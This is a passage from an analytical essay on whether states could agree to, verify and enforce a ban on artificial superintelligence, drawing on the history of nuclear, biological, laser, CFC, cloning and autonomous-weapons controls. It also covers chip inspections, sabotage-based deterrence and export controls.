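Khrushchev replied that inspections were unnecessary and that he had offered two or three a year only for the sake of agreement. On 1 April 1963 the United States and Britain reduced their demand to seven inspections a year, along with seven automatic seismic stations, according to a history of the American arms control agency held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). At the end of May, according to the IAEA, 34 senators proposed a resolution in favour of a partial ban. When the final talks opened in Moscow in July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer and said he would allow no inspections. Three weeks later the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere,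 in space and under water, where they did not need inspectors, but underground tests continued.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws a lesson from this for AI. The figures of three and seven visits were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and no seismologist had calculated that either number was enough.

This episode is fairly good evidence for the structural explanation. Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and both wrote afterwards that they wanted progress on arms control. Both knew that nuclear weapons were dangerous, yet they could not resolve a difference of four inspections a year. But neither government was wholly committed to stopping tests. The American military had opposed the earlier moratorium, and in August 1963 officials began preparing more powerful underground explosions. The two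 sides might have compromised on five inspections a year if both had wanted a complete ban more.

### What had changed by 1987

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and allowed intrusive inspections. Satellites alone could not verify compliance, because crews could move these missiles on trucks at night.

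The United States first asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Its officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America and could see stealth technology, radar and production methods. The CIA recommended having no inspections. The United States eventually settled for short-notice visits to listed sites and permanent monitoring of one missile factory in each country.

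The Soviet factory was a problem because it made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had identical first stages, and opening their containers would have revealed the design of the permitted one. In late 1983 the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor a factory's gates. Sandia built a full-scale test site, and American experts developed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the closed container. It showed inspectors which missile was inside and little else. The Soviets later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

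The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet forces in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him because they had decided that inspections would embarrass the generals without weakening the country. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power the year before, could also use inspections to monitor the military more closely.

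The INF Treaty therefore needed both engineering and political will. The inspectors also had an easier job than in 1963, because they visited agreed sites and did not have to go wherever an earthquake occurred. Vaynman's later book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), argues that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise fits this pattern. If Vaynman is right, future governments may accept what today's governments refuse.

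Changes in technology can also remove the need for inspections without anyone intending it. In 1964 a demand for inspections blocked a freeze on the superpowers' missiles. Part of the difficulty was that the Soviet Union launched its military missiles and its space rockets from similar pads. By the early 1970s it kept the missiles in underground silos, and in 1972 the two countries agreed to limit launchers without inspections. Coe and Vaynman give more of the credit to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that the rockets had become easier to tell apart.

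### Whether China would refuse

Chatham House's claim that China cannot accept such inspections is more convincing for training processes than for weights. Chinese companies already publish the weights of some of their best models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, so foreign inspectors would learn nothing new from seeing those. American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so they would have more to lose from inspection.

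China may have other reasons to refuse. A count of its chips would show the United States how well American export controls were working, and some of the chips are probably in military or intelligence facilities. Still, China does not reject inspectors on principle, since it accepts international inspections of its chemical industry and some civilian nuclear plants.

American behaviour is just as mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their offices, but an evaluator the company chooses is very different from a Chinese official. In 1991, after the discovery of a huge Soviet biological weapons programme, the United States opposed stronger international inspections mainly to protect its own biodefence work. General statements for or against inspection are easy to make, so the best test of either government would be its response to a specific offer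 that lists the sites and what inspectors could see there.

### Proving compliance without revealing content

Several proposals would let inspectors test an AI model without seeing its weights, much as X-ray scanners let them check missiles without exposing military secrets. The developer gives inspectors a fingerprint of the model's weights that cannot be used to reconstruct the model. It then loads the model into a sealed part of a computer that runs only programs both sides have approved. Inspectors run their tests there and use the fingerprint to confirm that the developer has not substituted a harmless model. They see the results, but the developer does not see the tests.

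Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this feature. Scher and Thiergart warn that these may not withstand attacks by a well-funded government that has the chips in its own building. They propose adding security processors to existing chips, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Each processor would compare the chip's memory with the work the operator had declared and report whether they matched. Another idea is to have an AI system examine the secret material and report only its conclusion, but nobody yet knows how to make one that two hostile governments would both trust.

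Limiting how much an inspection device can report protects a model's weights much better than it protects training methods. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights is a file of 8 × 10¹² bits, which someone could copy in 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If inspectors rigged a device to steal the file, but it could send only one yes-or-no answer a minute, it would need about 15 million years. But a valuable training method might fit on one page of text, which the same device could send in 17 days. Each side would therefore have to examine the device's design and test random copies before allowing it into a data centre.

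Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research. Researchers have since tested some in the laboratory. Gargiulo and Kulp's power-cable sensor is the closest equivalent of the missile scanner, but they tested it on only one chip, whereas Sandia tested its equipment at a full-scale site before the INF Treaty. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose for a data centre's outside cables is still a design.

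Daley also points out that better AI helps inspectors both to detect violations and to infer secrets from the same measurements. The missile negotiators did not face this difficulty to the same degree. A record of a chip's electric current that seems harmless today might reveal a model's structure to a more capable system in two years. Inspectors could reduce this risk by having the sensor delete its recordings and keep only the result, but then they could not recheck a doubtful case.

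### What engineering and political will could change

Greater fear of ASI could make the conflict less severe. Suppose leaders in the invented example come to think that an arms race would mean a loss of 20 for the two states instead of 10, while successful cheating is still worth 50. The inspecting state would then keep to the deal even if its inspectors' discoveries were worth up to 12, so inspections at any site and any time would be safe enough. Even satellites and spies, which have a 40 per cent chance of detecting cheating, would deter it. But if leaders also come to think that successful cheating is worth 100, that limit of 12 falls back to 2. The effect of greater fear therefore depends, as it does with the race itself, on whether people persuade leaders that ASI is deadly or only that it is powerful.

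The secrecy problem seems easiest to solve for large declared data centres. Inspectors can count chips without seeing model weights, and sensors could check for large training runs without revealing much about how a company does them. Limits on research are harder to verify, because inspectors would have to examine the methods that companies want to keep secret.

Hidden sites are even harder to inspect. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to look for clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, which could be in any military base or intelligence headquarters. Searching those places would require roughly the access that the United States proposed in the early 1980s and then decided it could not accept. A higher cap would make small hidden clusters less important, so inspectors could leave more secret buildings alone, but it would also allow more dangerous models.

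Governments can develop better inspection equipment before they agree on a ban. The INF Treaty came four years after the Pentagon's request to Sandia. If governments wait until they are frightened and then take equally long, the computation needed for a given AI capability will fall about 80-fold in those four years at the threefold yearly rate, and inspectors will have to search for much smaller clusters than they would today.

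## Enforcing a ban and dealing with states outside it

A government that has signed a ban can still break it, either in secret or by openly expelling the inspectors. How tempted it is to do so depends on what it would gain, what it would lose, and how likely the other members are to stop it before it finishes.

### What deters a state from cheating

Let q be the chance that the other members catch a cheating state in time, G what the state gains if it succeeds, and S what it loses if they catch it. The state can expect to lose by cheating when qS > (1 − q)G, or equivalently when q > G/(G + S).

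Suppose G is 10 and S is 5, so q must exceed two thirds to deter cheating, and the others have a 10 per cent chance of detecting the project each month. If the project takes 12 months, q is about 0.72. The expected loss of 3.6 is greater than the expected gain of 2.8, so the state complies. If the project takes six months, q falls to about 0.47. The expected gain is 5.3 and the expected loss is 2.3, so the state cheats.

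| Time to break out | Chance of detection at 10% a month | Penalty needed at that rate | Monthly detection needed if the penalty is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 90 | 67% |
| 3 months | 27% | 27 | 31% |
| 6 months | 47% | 11.3 | 17% |
| 12 months | 72% | 3.9 | 9% |
| 24 months | 92% | 0.9 | 5% |

Halving the time a breakout takes from 12 months to six nearly triples the penalty needed to deter it, so the speed of a breakout matters as much as the punishment.

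Nobody knows how much computation ASI requires, so nobody knows how long a breakout would take. But a state that seized the largest data centre of May 2026 could repeat the largest known training run in about 19 days. If governments dismantled all AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips in their draft agreement so that people could go on using existing AI. The agreement relies instead on inspection and the will to enforce the rules.

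Members must also detect a violation early enough to respond. If they take three months to agree on the evidence and act, they must discover a 12-month project within its first nine months. Their chance of doing so is 61 per cent, which is low enough to make cheating worthwhile again. Scher and colleagues therefore set short deadlines. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the Executive Council orders an inspection, the state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

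The weak point is ordering an inspection, because the council needs consensus. The United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. Under the draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of the council could order an inspection over their objections.

Persuasion can change G, the gain a leader expects. If G is 10, cheating is worthwhile unless the project would take more than about ten and a half months. A leader who has come to fear her own ASI might lower G to 5, and then seven months is enough to deter her. But if she learns only that ASI is powerful and raises G to 20, the project has to take more than 15 months.

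### Sanctions and force

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the council could respond to a violation by demanding closer monitoring, taking away AI hardware or calling for sanctions. Members could also restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution.

These penalties can take years to hurt a state, so they are poorly suited to stopping a project that takes months. A state that loses its supply of new chips can still use the ones it has. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and years of UN sanctions have not made it disarm. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, but only after long negotiations.

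The draft therefore permits "Protective Actions" as a last resort. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build ASI could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It would have to keep the attack proportionate, limit harm to civilians, and publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review each attack afterwards.

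The clause requires no vote before an attack, so the American and Chinese vetoes would not prevent one. It also covers states outside the agreement. Most arms control treaties leave such threats implicit, but Scher and colleagues think an explicit threat deters better and is harder to abuse.

Precedents for enforcing a ban by force include the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. No country bombed North Korea's weapons sites after it had tested one. The threat of force is therefore credible against most countries but much less so against China or the United States, which are the most likely to succeed in building ASI. A government's promise not to retaliate would also be unreliable once its data centres had been attacked.

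### Deterrence by sabotage

If the two powers can veto any finding against themselves, each must ultimately rely on its own threats to make the other comply. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy based on such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain permanent dominance, and that because every government knows this, none would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

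The sabotage would start with covert interference in a training run and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and beyond. Governments would tell each other what would provoke each step. They would also build data centres far from cities and open them to some inspection, to make a crisis less likely to turn into a war. Hendrycks's example of a red line is a project in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help, which he calls an "intelligence recursion".

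The comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly apt. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows why this makes it safe to wait. If a first strike costs 5, has a 10 per cent chance of disarming the enemy, and otherwise brings retaliation that costs 100, it is worthwhile only for a prize above 950. If the chance of disarming the enemy were 90 per cent, a prize of 17 would be enough. A state that loses a race to AGI may be unable to retaliate, so it has to act before the winner finishes. MAIM is therefore a plan for prevention, and a government following it must judge correctly when a rival is getting close to AGI.

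In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence and doubts that MAIM meets them. A red line has to be clear and visible from outside, and a rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing it. But each new model takes over only a little more of the research, so no single step seems to justify an attack. Abecassis also thinks recursive self-improvement might be over before anyone could respond.

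In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most projections put the time from recursion to ASI at months to years. They add that threats can work without exact boundaries. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit lies.

The disagreement about speed probably matters more than the one about clarity. If spies had a 10 per cent chance each month of detecting a recursion, they would notice one that took two years 92 per cent of the time and one that took two weeks about 5 per cent of the time. Vague threats may well deter an attack on a power grid, which everyone would notice within minutes, but they are less suited to deterring research inside a rival's laboratory.

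Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm, as American officials seem to have done before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Spies would also have to follow a dozen or more laboratories, many with several sites. The spying could provoke a crisis, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to ASI also learns how to build it.

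Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. Arnold imagines that China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the United States takes this for a bid for superintelligence. Such a mistake could easily happen. Suppose, for illustration, that one large project in 50 is dangerous, and that spies flag 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Nearly three quarters of the flagged projects would be harmless. If each side expects the other to attack on such evidence, each has a reason to attack first.

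Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to ASI has these dangers, with or without MAIM. That is true of the spying and the fear, but governments that have publicly promised to attack suspicious projects will find it harder to wait for better evidence.

The sabotage might also fail. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good one. MIRI estimates that even Stuxnet disabled only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly, which slowed both countries' AI development without stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would work better than this, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground and most companies guard their secrets badly.

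Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation raise a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it. In the calculation above, S is then little more than the money spent. If S is 1 and the gain is 10, the chance of detection has to exceed 91 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of detection each month, the project would have to last almost two years to reach that level. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage would still slow a determined rival, force it to spend money on defences and reveal its intentions. They are then defending sabotage as a delaying tactic, and they concede much of the point about deterrence.

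To raise S, a government would have to threaten things other than the AI project, which brings it closer to war. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if companies learn to resist cyberattacks, missiles will be the only threat left. Governments also have not told each other what they would do. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that it is unclear what states' red lines on AI are and whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of an American deterrence strategy for AI a significant gap. But it calls for the United States to deter attacks on American AI, and MAIM requires China to be able to threaten those attacks.

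Two proposals from RAND researchers would reduce the pressure to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive a conflict. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A country that can survive an attack has less reason to panic, but its AI projects are also harder to stop, which would weaken enforcement of a ban.

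MIRI suggests drawing the red lines much earlier, at advanced chip factories and large data centres, which are visible by satellite and take years to build. The red line would then be roughly the same as a treaty limit, and the threat of sabotage would enforce it. This seems to be the most defensible version of the idea, but governments would have to give up the AI progress that Hendrycks and his colleagues hoped to keep.

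### Rules without police

Companies are easier to punish than states, provided other countries help. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, looks for lessons in the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities. The court acts only when national courts are unwilling or unable to, a principle known as complementarity. An AI treaty could copy this by leaving each country to police its own laboratories, with international enforcement only when a country failed to do so.

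The International Criminal Court has no police force, so it depends on its members to arrest suspects, and they do not always do so. In September 2024 President Vladimir Putin visited Mongolia, a member of the court, which had issued a warrant for him the year before. Mongolia did not arrest him and received him with an honour guard. The United States, China and Russia have never joined the court.

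Pearce is particularly worried that a company could do forbidden work in a country with lax rules and sell the results elsewhere. Members could close this loophole by barring the company's products from their markets, wherever it had trained them. The EU can already fine a company up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover for selling a prohibited kind of AI. The threat of lost revenue should deter most businesses, but it would do little to deter a military laboratory that has nothing to sell.

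### States that never join

A ban that binds only the leading states gives others time to catch up. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years.

Their remedy is to deny AI chips to every state outside the agreement. Under the earlier draft on the book's website, regulators would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else. They would judge each sale of chip-making equipment separately, even between members, by the risk that the buyer would later leave the agreement. According to MIRI's summary of the later draft, members need not enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but they must not obstruct reasonable efforts by others to do so.

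The United States and China could not cut off a country's chip supply on their own. The United States would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, where the essential suppliers are based, as it already does for its export controls. China's main contribution would be to refuse to sell its own chips to countries that others had cut off.

That contribution is becoming more valuable. Huawei and Cambricon are set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers as Nvidia retreats, according to Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026). Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take nearly all of that market. Although Huawei still trails Nvidia's best chips, it is also looking to markets abroad, such as Malaysia and Egypt, and plans to sell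 its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026)).

Memory remains a bottleneck. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer yet makes high-bandwidth memory in large quantities, and that Huawei ships its own without saying who produces it. For now, the United States and its partners could probably keep most countries from building a large cluster even if China objected. In several years they may not be able to, but if China joined the embargo, outsiders would still have almost nowhere to buy the hardware.

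Since 19 November 2026, American export controls have required companies to hold a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

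If Moonshot is right, control over chips can slow even a leading company, and a treaty would need a similar rule to stop outsiders from renting chips they cannot buy. But the same rule gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, whose growth will make later American threats less effective. The rule also lets Washington offer chip sales in return for China accepting a ban. China's imported chips would then sit in inspected buildings, so the United States would lose less by selling them. For the offer to work, Chinese leaders would have to believe that Congress would let the sales continue.

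Other countries would receive access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, along with promises of security. Scher and colleagues also suggest pooling resources so that a country could benefit from AI without paying for its own programme. The model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered help with nuclear power to states that agreed not to build nuclear weapons. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left to do so. The world has lived with those exceptions, but a single country that built ASI could defeat a ban on it.

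The AI bargain is in one way fairer than the nuclear one, because the United States and China would give up ASI themselves, whereas five countries kept their nuclear weapons. Most governments would also give up little, since they could not afford to build a frontier model anyway. The difficult cases are rich states that already own many chips. A state with 100,000 H100s could match the largest known training run in about five months without buying any more. An embargo would come too late to stop it, so the members would have to either make it a better offer or threaten force.

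### Leaving the agreement

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can leave with 90 days' notice. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice to leave their proposed agreement, which would give the other members time to make sure that a departing state had given up its chips, so that leaving would not enable it to build ASI.

The withdrawal clause demands most from a state when it is least inclined to cooperate. It also penalizes a compliant member that leaves because another member cheated. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, saying that Russia had broken it. If the United States left an AI agreement because it had caught China cheating, it would have to surrender its own chips while China still had some hidden. It would do better to stay and use the clause on force, or to ignore the withdrawal rules altogether.

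Scher and colleagues mention physical barriers that would not depend on goodwill. The two powers could install switches in each other's data centres that permanently shut down the chips. They could also make new chips stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences, or place important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. The licences would have to expire quickly, because the largest site can repeat the largest known training run in only 19 days.

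Any of these barriers would make an open breakout much slower, and governments could design most of them without a scientific breakthrough. But the same data centres would also run the AI that banks, hospitals and ministries use. A government would let a rival install the shutdown switch only if it feared ASI more than it feared the rival turning off that AI during an unrelated dispute.

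## What brought about earlier bans, and what blocked others

Governments have banned several technologies because of the harm they could do, and have tried and failed to ban others. Four questions help compare these attempts with a ban on ASI: whether leaders were convinced of the danger, what a cheater could gain, whether other states could check compliance, and whether people had a substitute for what they gave up. If the persuasion explanation is right, bans should have followed once leaders were convinced. If the structural explanation is right, bans should have failed wherever cheating offered large gains and was hard to detect, even when leaders understood the danger.

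### Two weapons that armies could do without

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Biological weapons act slowly and their effects depend on the weather, so they are unreliable in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. An effective biological weapon would mainly have helped poorer countries, which could copy it cheaply. The United States therefore had little to lose by giving up biological weapons, even if other countries kept theirs.

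The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy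 head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders shared this belief, they behaved like a state in an assurance game that cannot check whether its rival is complying.

Blinding lasers were easier to give up. By the early 1990s, several armies were developing portable lasers that could destroy a soldier's eyesight from far away. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Sweden campaigned for a ban, which the US Defense Department opposed until September 1995. A month later, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties decide by consensus, adopted a protocol against them. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that could blind, but a Chinese company had already advertised a similar weapon.

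The laser protocol has no inspectors either, but no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale. Commanders gave up little under the ban, because they could still shoot enemy soldiers and use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and damage sensors. They also had reason to fear a cheap weapon that any enemy could use against their own troops.

### How industry came to accept a ban on CFCs

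Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments turned the limit into a near-total ban.

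The blog post *What does it take to ban a thing?* collects several accounts of the ban on CFCs. In the early 1980s, eighteen companies made most of the world's CFCs. The American company DuPont made about a quarter, but they brought in only 3 per cent of its sales. American business opposed a ban until 1986, when DuPont saw that it could sell substitutes. The US government then led the push for a treaty, while European governments resisted until their own companies, such as ICI, also had substitutes. The blogger, who claims no expertise, concludes that companies oppose a ban while it would cost them money and support it once they can profit from it.

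This explains when DuPont changed its position, but not why it looked for substitutes. According to one account in the post, DuPont began investing heavily in them once the science was clear. Consumers were also boycotting products containing CFCs, and the United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The new refrigerants did not go on sale until around 1990, so governments signed before the substitutes were ready. Concern about the ozone layer helped create the substitutes, which made a ban cheap enough to accept.

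What governments believed also changed what they expected to gain by refusing an agreement. American officials estimated in 1987 that the Montreal Protocol would benefit the United States far more than it cost, mainly by preventing skin cancer. Because the United States expected to gain from its own restraint, it was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

Compliance was fairly easy to check because there were few producers and CFCs stay in the air for decades, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

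AI companies would find it harder than DuPont did to switch products. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier models for nearly all their income. One reader of the blog post suggested that narrow AI, built for particular tasks, might satisfy people long enough that they would not risk building anything more general. Another doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between the two, since more general systems are also more profitable. If the second reader is right, companies would keep moving towards the banned systems.

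### Agreement on the danger without agreement on a ban

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning human babies. The treaty failed, even though hardly any government defended such cloning. No state had much to gain from it either, since a cloned child would take 20 years to grow up and might have no special abilities.

Governments disagreed about which kinds of human cloning to ban. The United States, Costa Rica and many Catholic countries wanted to ban all of it, including the cloning of embryos for medical research, while Britain, Belgium and others wanted to ban only the cloning of babies. In November 2003 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. In March 2005 the Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against all human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Scientists soon found a way to make similar stem cells without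 embryos, which removed much of the need for research cloning, but governments still have not agreed on a treaty.

Supporters of a ban on ASI could divide in the same way. Governments might agree that nobody should build it but disagree about open-weight models or limits on research.

Even so, almost nobody pursues human cloning. Grace cites it as a valuable technology that countries avoid without any explicit international agreement. She adds that a scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. National laws and social disapproval seem to have been enough, partly because a country that abstains loses very little if another goes ahead. The loss from abstaining could be far greater with ASI.

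The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, by contrast, has a clear text, but no country with nuclear weapons has signed or joined it. Governments adopted it in 2017 by 122 votes to one. It has 75 members and another 26 signatories, together a majority of the world's countries, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

The first review conference of the nuclear weapons ban treaty ended on 4 December 2026. Members agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). In their declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" but also expressed alarm that states are relying more on deterrence (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). The last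 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired that February without a successor.

Leaders of nuclear-armed states know that these weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people. But they do not believe that giving them up under a ban would make their own countries safer, and each country would be exposed if a rival secretly kept some.

A ban on ASI that the United States and China refused to join might look much like the nuclear treaty, but it could have more effect if its members included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, where the essential chip suppliers are based. However, all three depend on the United States for their security, so they are unlikely to use their power over the chip supply against Washington's wishes.

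### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade. In November 2026, CCW members met in Geneva for a review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to such negotiations, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

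The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. It asked a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and left open whether the result would be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which had campaigned against blinding lasers, regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be viewed less favourably (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

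In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) describes how a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened, although a clear majority had backed it. By Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night the supporters gave up the word "protocol" to try to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning they offered to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for stronger rules, but Jurist and ABC News describe the same result.

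The United States preferred voluntary norms to a ban on autonomous weapons, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. Both also had a military reason to resist a ban. Remotely piloted drones are only a partial substitute, because an enemy can jam the radio link to the pilot, which a drone that chooses its own targets does not need. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a software update could turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one.

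The consensus rule gave Russia and the United States vetoes over a treaty on autonomous weapons. The CCW banned blinding lasers under the same rule in 1995 because the major military powers were willing to give those weapons up. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can now negotiate outside the CCW, as other governments did with landmines and cluster bombs, but the United States, Russia, China and India have stayed out of both resulting treaties.

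### What the cases have in common

The table compares the six cases with a ban on ASI.

| Technology | Were leaders convinced? | What a cheater could gain | Could others check? | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | American leaders saw little use for them; Soviet leaders did | A secret weapon of uncertain value | No | Nuclear weapons | Treaty, which the Soviet Union broke |
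| CFCs, 1987 | Mostly | Modest profits | Yes, fairly well | On the way | Treaty, mostly kept |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Little | Hardly | Ordinary weapons and other lasers | Treaty, apparently kept |
| Human cloning, 2005 | About babies, but not research | Little | Hardly | None yet for research | Declaration that binds nobody |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Of the danger, but not of a ban | A decisive advantage | Partly | None | Treaty without any nuclear-armed state |
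| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Many, but not in Washington or Moscow | A military advantage | Hardly | Partial | More talks |
| ASI | Few | Dominance, if the maker can control it | Large sites only | Existing and narrow AI, for some uses | No treaty |

The powers that mattered most accepted a ban only when they had, or expected to have, a substitute for the banned technology. They refused when keeping the technology offered a large military advantage. This favours the structural explanation. But a good substitute also reduces what a cheater can gain, so six cases cannot show whether the availability of a substitute or the gain from cheating matters more.

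Verification had less effect on whether states signed bans than Koonin's argument implies, since they banned germ weapons and blinding lasers without inspections. A dispute over inspections did keep underground nuclear tests legal in 1963, but nuclear tests mattered more to the United States and the Soviet Union than those weapons did. When cheating seems to offer little, states may sign without being able to check whether others comply. This is risky because one side may privately value the weapon more than the other thinks, as the Soviet germ programme showed.

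Belief alone was not enough in the cases of cloning and nuclear weapons. But neither case really tests Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that leaders who understood ASI would not want it, because a government can own nuclear weapons for decades without being destroyed by them. If leaders accepted that claim, the bottom row of the table would look more like the row for blinding lasers. The CFC case is the best evidence that beliefs can change the stakes in this way, though much less money was involved.

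### Whether states give up only what they do not want

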